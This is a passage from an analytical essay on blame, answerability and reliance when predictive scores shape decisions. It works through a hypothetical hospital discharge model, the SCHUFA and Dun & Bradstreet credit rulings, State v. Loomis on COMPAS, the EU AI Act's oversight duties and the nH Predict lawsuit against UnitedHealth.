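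The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When the design failed to meet them, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but there was no detectable effect on how much they blamed the nurse. The effects were modest, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board, after allowing for the other factors. Participants seem to have treated blame as something several people can deserve at once, rather than as a fixed amount to share out. That is reasonable in principle, since one person's carelessness does not reduce another's. But exposing a bad design may therefore do little to protect the nurse who had to use it from blame.

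These ratings are evidence of whom people will blame, but not of who deserves blame. They matter to a hospital because staff and patients may reject rules that seem arbitrary. A hospital that wants to treat its nurses fairly after a death may have to explain why the nurse closest to the patient was not at fault.

### One death in three versions

A 74-year-old woman dies at home three days after leaving hospital. The table shows where each kind of responsibility mainly lies in three versions of the case.

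| What went wrong | Accountability | Answerability | Attributability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician ignored a sound warning | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician |
| The developer concealed that the scores were too low for the patient's group | Developer | Developer for the score, clinician for relying on it | Clinician for the weighing of harms, developer for the tolerated error |
| The hospital used predicted cost as a measure of need | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

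In the first version, a well-tested model put the woman's risk at 0.35. The clinician saw the figure and had time to act on it, but sent the woman home without examining her or recording a reason. If the clinician believed the figure and weighed only the harms of a missed deterioration and a needless stay, she treated the first as less than 1.9 times as bad as the second. If she dismissed the figure without checking it, her decision reflected carelessness about evidence. In both cases the decision was the clinician's, and she is the one who should explain it.

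The clinician is to blame for the careless decision, but not for the patient being among the 35 per cent who die. She would have been just as careless if the patient had lived, although the family would probably never have complained. She could defend the same discharge if she had overruled the warning for a good reason, such as respecting the values of a patient who understood the risk and wanted to spend whatever time she had left at home.

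In the second version, the woman was on dialysis and had a score of 0.06. The company's tests had shown that 24 per cent of dialysis patients with such scores deteriorated, but it left this out of the documents because a large sale was close. The clinician examined her, found nothing alarming and sent her home. A risk of 0.24 is above both the 9:1 and the 4:1 threshold, so either clinician would have kept her in if the score had been right. The clinician's values led to the discharge only because the score was wrong, and it was the company that was willing to accept more deaths among dialysis patients.

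The company could foresee the harm, knew how hospitals used the scores and could have issued a warning, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that it only supplied information. Only the company can explain why the score was 0.06, although the clinician can explain why she trusted it. The hospital also deserves some blame if it never asked for results by patient group, but that would not reduce the company's blame for hiding what it knew.

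In the third version, the discharge was reasonable, but the woman needed nurses to visit her afterwards. The hospital offered visits to patients with the highest "need scores", which came from a model trained to predict cost. She had cost little because she lived far from the clinic and often missed appointments, so nobody visited her. The company had labelled the output "predicted cost", and the hospital's managers had renamed it. Researchers had already publicised the danger of using cost to measure need. The managers are therefore to blame for a choice they could have investigated, and the company shares the blame if it knew about the new label and said nothing.

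The clinician might have wanted the sickest patients to get the visits, so the refusal did not express her values. It may not have expressed a wish to save money either, if the managers sincerely thought that cost and need were the same. It did express how little care the managers took to find out whom the score would miss. The clinician would be partly to blame only if she could see how ill the woman was and could order a visit herself.

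If the family asks for an explanation, the managers could make matters worse by replying that an objective system had found the woman's need to be low. The managers were responsible for follow-up care, gave the model a part in allocating it and presented the score as a neutral measure of need. Their reply hides their choice of measure, so it meets Rubel and colleagues' definition of agency laundering. The family might never learn that the hospital had ranked her by how much her care was likely to cost.

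## When the law treats a score as the decision

In 2018, a German woman complained that a credit agency would not explain the score that had apparently led a lender to refuse her a loan. The agency replied that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The European Union's highest court did not accept this argument, which a developer of predictive software might also make.

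### The SCHUFA judgment

The agency was SCHUFA, a private company that sells lenders predictions about their customers, such as how likely a customer is to repay a loan. It groups people with comparable characteristics and expects them to behave similarly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) identifies the woman only as OQ. After a lender turned her down, she asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent (Nathan Genicot, *To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023) and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets.

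The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article covers an act that meets three conditions: it is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

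The Court of Justice found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The scores also had a significant enough effect on applicants, since the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Producing a score is therefore an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Having a bank employee read OQ's application and sign the refusal would not have changed how SCHUFA produced the score.

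The court was also concerned that people could be left without an explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them. SCHUFA could have withheld this information on the ground that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have provided it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judgment is thus mainly about answerability, and it places the duty to explain the score on the company that calculated it.

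SCHUFA's point was reasonable, though, because a bank that refuses everyone below 90 per cent has weighed defaults against lost customers, and SCHUFA has not. This shows only that the bank also made a decision. The court did not have to choose between the bank and SCHUFA, and it did not consider who would be to blame for a mistaken refusal.

Credit scoring can still be lawful after the ruling. Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

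The discharge model is only a partial parallel, because the hospital scores its own patients instead of buying scores from an agency. But if the hospital's clinicians sign forty forms before noon and follow the score almost every time, a court that applied the same reasoning might conclude that the score was the decision and the signatures were a formality.

### What a company must explain

The judgment left open what an explanation must contain, a question the court addressed in a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian operator rejected a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her score was in fact good.

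An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least a sufficient reason why it could not. The court enforcing this finding was unsure what the company should do. The Court of Justice answered that the company must enable the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. It said that handing over an algorithm is not enough, and that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be appropriate.

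datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the requirement to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied". A leaflet about how credit scoring generally works would not meet it.

Suppose Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer 55 points, the operator required 60, and an old unpaid bill had lowered her score by 8 points. If she learns about the bill, she can pay it or show that it was never hers. But Dun & Bradstreet would need to know the operator's cut-off to tell her that the operator refused her the contract because of the bill. A full explanation may therefore need information from both companies.

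The judgment also limits trade secrecy as a defence. A company that says an explanation would reveal its secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the customer's, and the customer may never see the formula. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The moral principle here is that anyone whose figures strongly affect other people's opportunities owes them reasons they can use. This duty covers only some of the developer's choices. The woman with pneumonia could learn that a low oxygen reading raised her score, but probably not why the company counted readmissions and left out pain.

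### A risk score at sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court placed the main duties on the judge who used a score rather than on the company that produced it. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

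The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check a secret formula, that scores based on group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

The Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that came with the scores, that a sentence is still individual if the score is only one factor, and that taking account of sex makes the scores more accurate. The first reason would probably fail under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, because Loomis knew the inputs but not how the program had used them.

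Under the Wisconsin ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and what conditions to impose. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score cannot be the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision would be safe, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

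These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who concludes that someone cannot live safely in the community has a strong reason to send them to prison, so using the score to answer the permitted question largely answers the forbidden one too.

In her concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack tries to clarify the limit by saying that a court may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. It is hard to see how a judge could follow this exactly. She has no reason to read the score unless it can affect her decision, and if it does, she has relied on it to some extent.

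### Whether warnings can limit reliance

The Wisconsin court also required every sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to include written warnings. The warnings had to tell the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised the question of whether the tool overrates the risk of minority offenders. They also had to state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its developer did not design it for sentencing.

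These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt a score but little idea what to do about it. If a Black defendant scores 8 out of 10, a judge who reads that the tool may overrate the risk of such defendants does not learn whether to treat the 8 as a 7 or a 4, or to ignore it. The justices could not have told her, because they said they were in no position to evaluate the research. They had also refused a brief from Northpointe, the tool's developer, as Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in her concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*.

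The ruling may not change much in practice. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin says a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal. The reporter concludes that judges may find the instructions hard to follow. The students in the early flight experiments had a similar warning but still usually followed the computer aid when it gave a wrong instruction.

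The duty to give independent reasons seems more useful, because people tend to check more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision. But a judge can find those reasons after seeing the score. The judge who sentenced Loomis later said he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

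The judge may have been right that the sentence would have been the same without the score, but people often misjudge what influenced them. Even if he was right, he could still have relied on the score, just as someone can lean on a handrail while climbing stairs they could have climbed without it. The score was also weak corroboration, because COMPAS bases its risk scores largely on criminal history. The judge had already considered that history, so he risked counting the same facts twice.

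The principle behind *Loomis* is that a decision is still a person's own if they can defend it without the score. This is a sensible test of whether the judge is answerable, but it doesn't reliably show whether the score influenced the judge, and it requires nothing of the developer.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The courts in these cases examined how people had already used a score, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes many of its duties before anyone uses a system, based on the system's intended purpose. Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its ability to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", so a developer cannot avoid the Act by supplying a probability instead of advice.

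Most of the demanding rules apply to high-risk systems, including many that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list of high-risk uses if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence decisions. A system may qualify for this exemption if it only performs a preparatory task for a later assessment, such as translating or indexing documents.

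The exemption never covers profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including by predicting their health, finances or behaviour. A program that translates applicants' certificates may be exempt, but one that predicts which applicants will leave within a year is not, even if a recruiter reads every application. The discharge model would probably count as high-risk on separate grounds, as medical software that needs an independent assessment before sale. Article 6(3) does not exempt software classified that way.

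Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret an output correctly and to disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides "information or recommendations" for a human decision. Legislators thus recognised that people may defer to information as well as to advice. However, awareness has the same weakness as Wisconsin's warnings, and the power to override helps only those overseers who have the time and knowledge to use it.

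The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act is based on the principle that developers must prepare for the ways people are likely to misuse a prediction, regardless of who signs the decision.

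### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will need care in a nursing facility after they leave hospital. The tool comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the American government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth uses the tool but says its predictions do not decide anything. *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* (Becker's) reports that the families of two members who had died brought the case, which *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (Clough, 2025) dates to November 2023. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to deny care wrongfully.

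InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation in which the health news site STAT claimed that managers had told clinical employees to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days. If that target applied to each patient, employees would have had less than five hours' leeway in either direction on a stay predicted to last 20 days.

UnitedHealth rejects the allegations. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson says the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions depend on the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. SCHUFA had argued that somebody else made the decision, but UnitedHealth goes further and says the prediction is not used to make coverage decisions.

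In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' claims but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The remaining question is whether the company kept to this. An organisation that promises a human decision is morally obliged to provide one, however good its software is.

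The March 2026 order covers what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. The company objected that one question rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage determinations. The court left that dispute for later but ordered the company to produce documents about the tool's goals, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to disclose documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care, but not the source code. This seems the right priority for a dispute about reliance, because while the code might show why the tool predicted 20 days, a bonus scheme could show whether an employee felt free to approve 25.

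The order also cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Heavy reliance on the tool could explain the increase, but so could a general decision to be stricter.

By August 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota had not ruled on whether the tool decided coverage. Its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until September to submit expert evidence on whether they could sue on behalf of a wider group. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families were still opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a late defence.

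### Reliance as a legal test

The central issue in all three disputes over who decided is how far the decision-maker actually relied on the score. A test of reliance is attractive because an organisation cannot pass it just by having a human sign the form, but reliance is hard to observe.

Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 900 of those 970 anyway because of missed payments in its own records, the score changed 70 decisions. If it would have refused 300 anyway, the score changed 670. The bank refused "almost all" of the low scorers in both cases, so the refusal rate alone cannot show how much it relied on the score.

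A court could learn more by comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off, who should be alike in most other ways. If the bank lends to 85 per cent of those just above and 5 per cent of those just below, the score probably settles most cases near the cut-off. But this method requires a cut-off and many similar cases. A court reviewing a single prison sentence has neither, and may have little evidence except the judge's own account.

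Genicot points out that the same credit score could be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion but not when another treats it as one factor among several. Yet the agency that supplies the score must give people some of the required information before it processes their data, when it may not know how banks, landlords, employers or insurers will use the score. Genicot suggests that the law could treat every credit score as a decision. He compares this with the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose people's scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are for.

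Such a rule would work well for explanations, since an agency can explain a score without knowing what a bank did with it. But it would be a poor basis for blame, because an agency may have had no way of knowing that a bank was ignoring its advice. The agency could ask its customers how often they refuse people with low scores, but a test of reliance gives it a motive not to find out.
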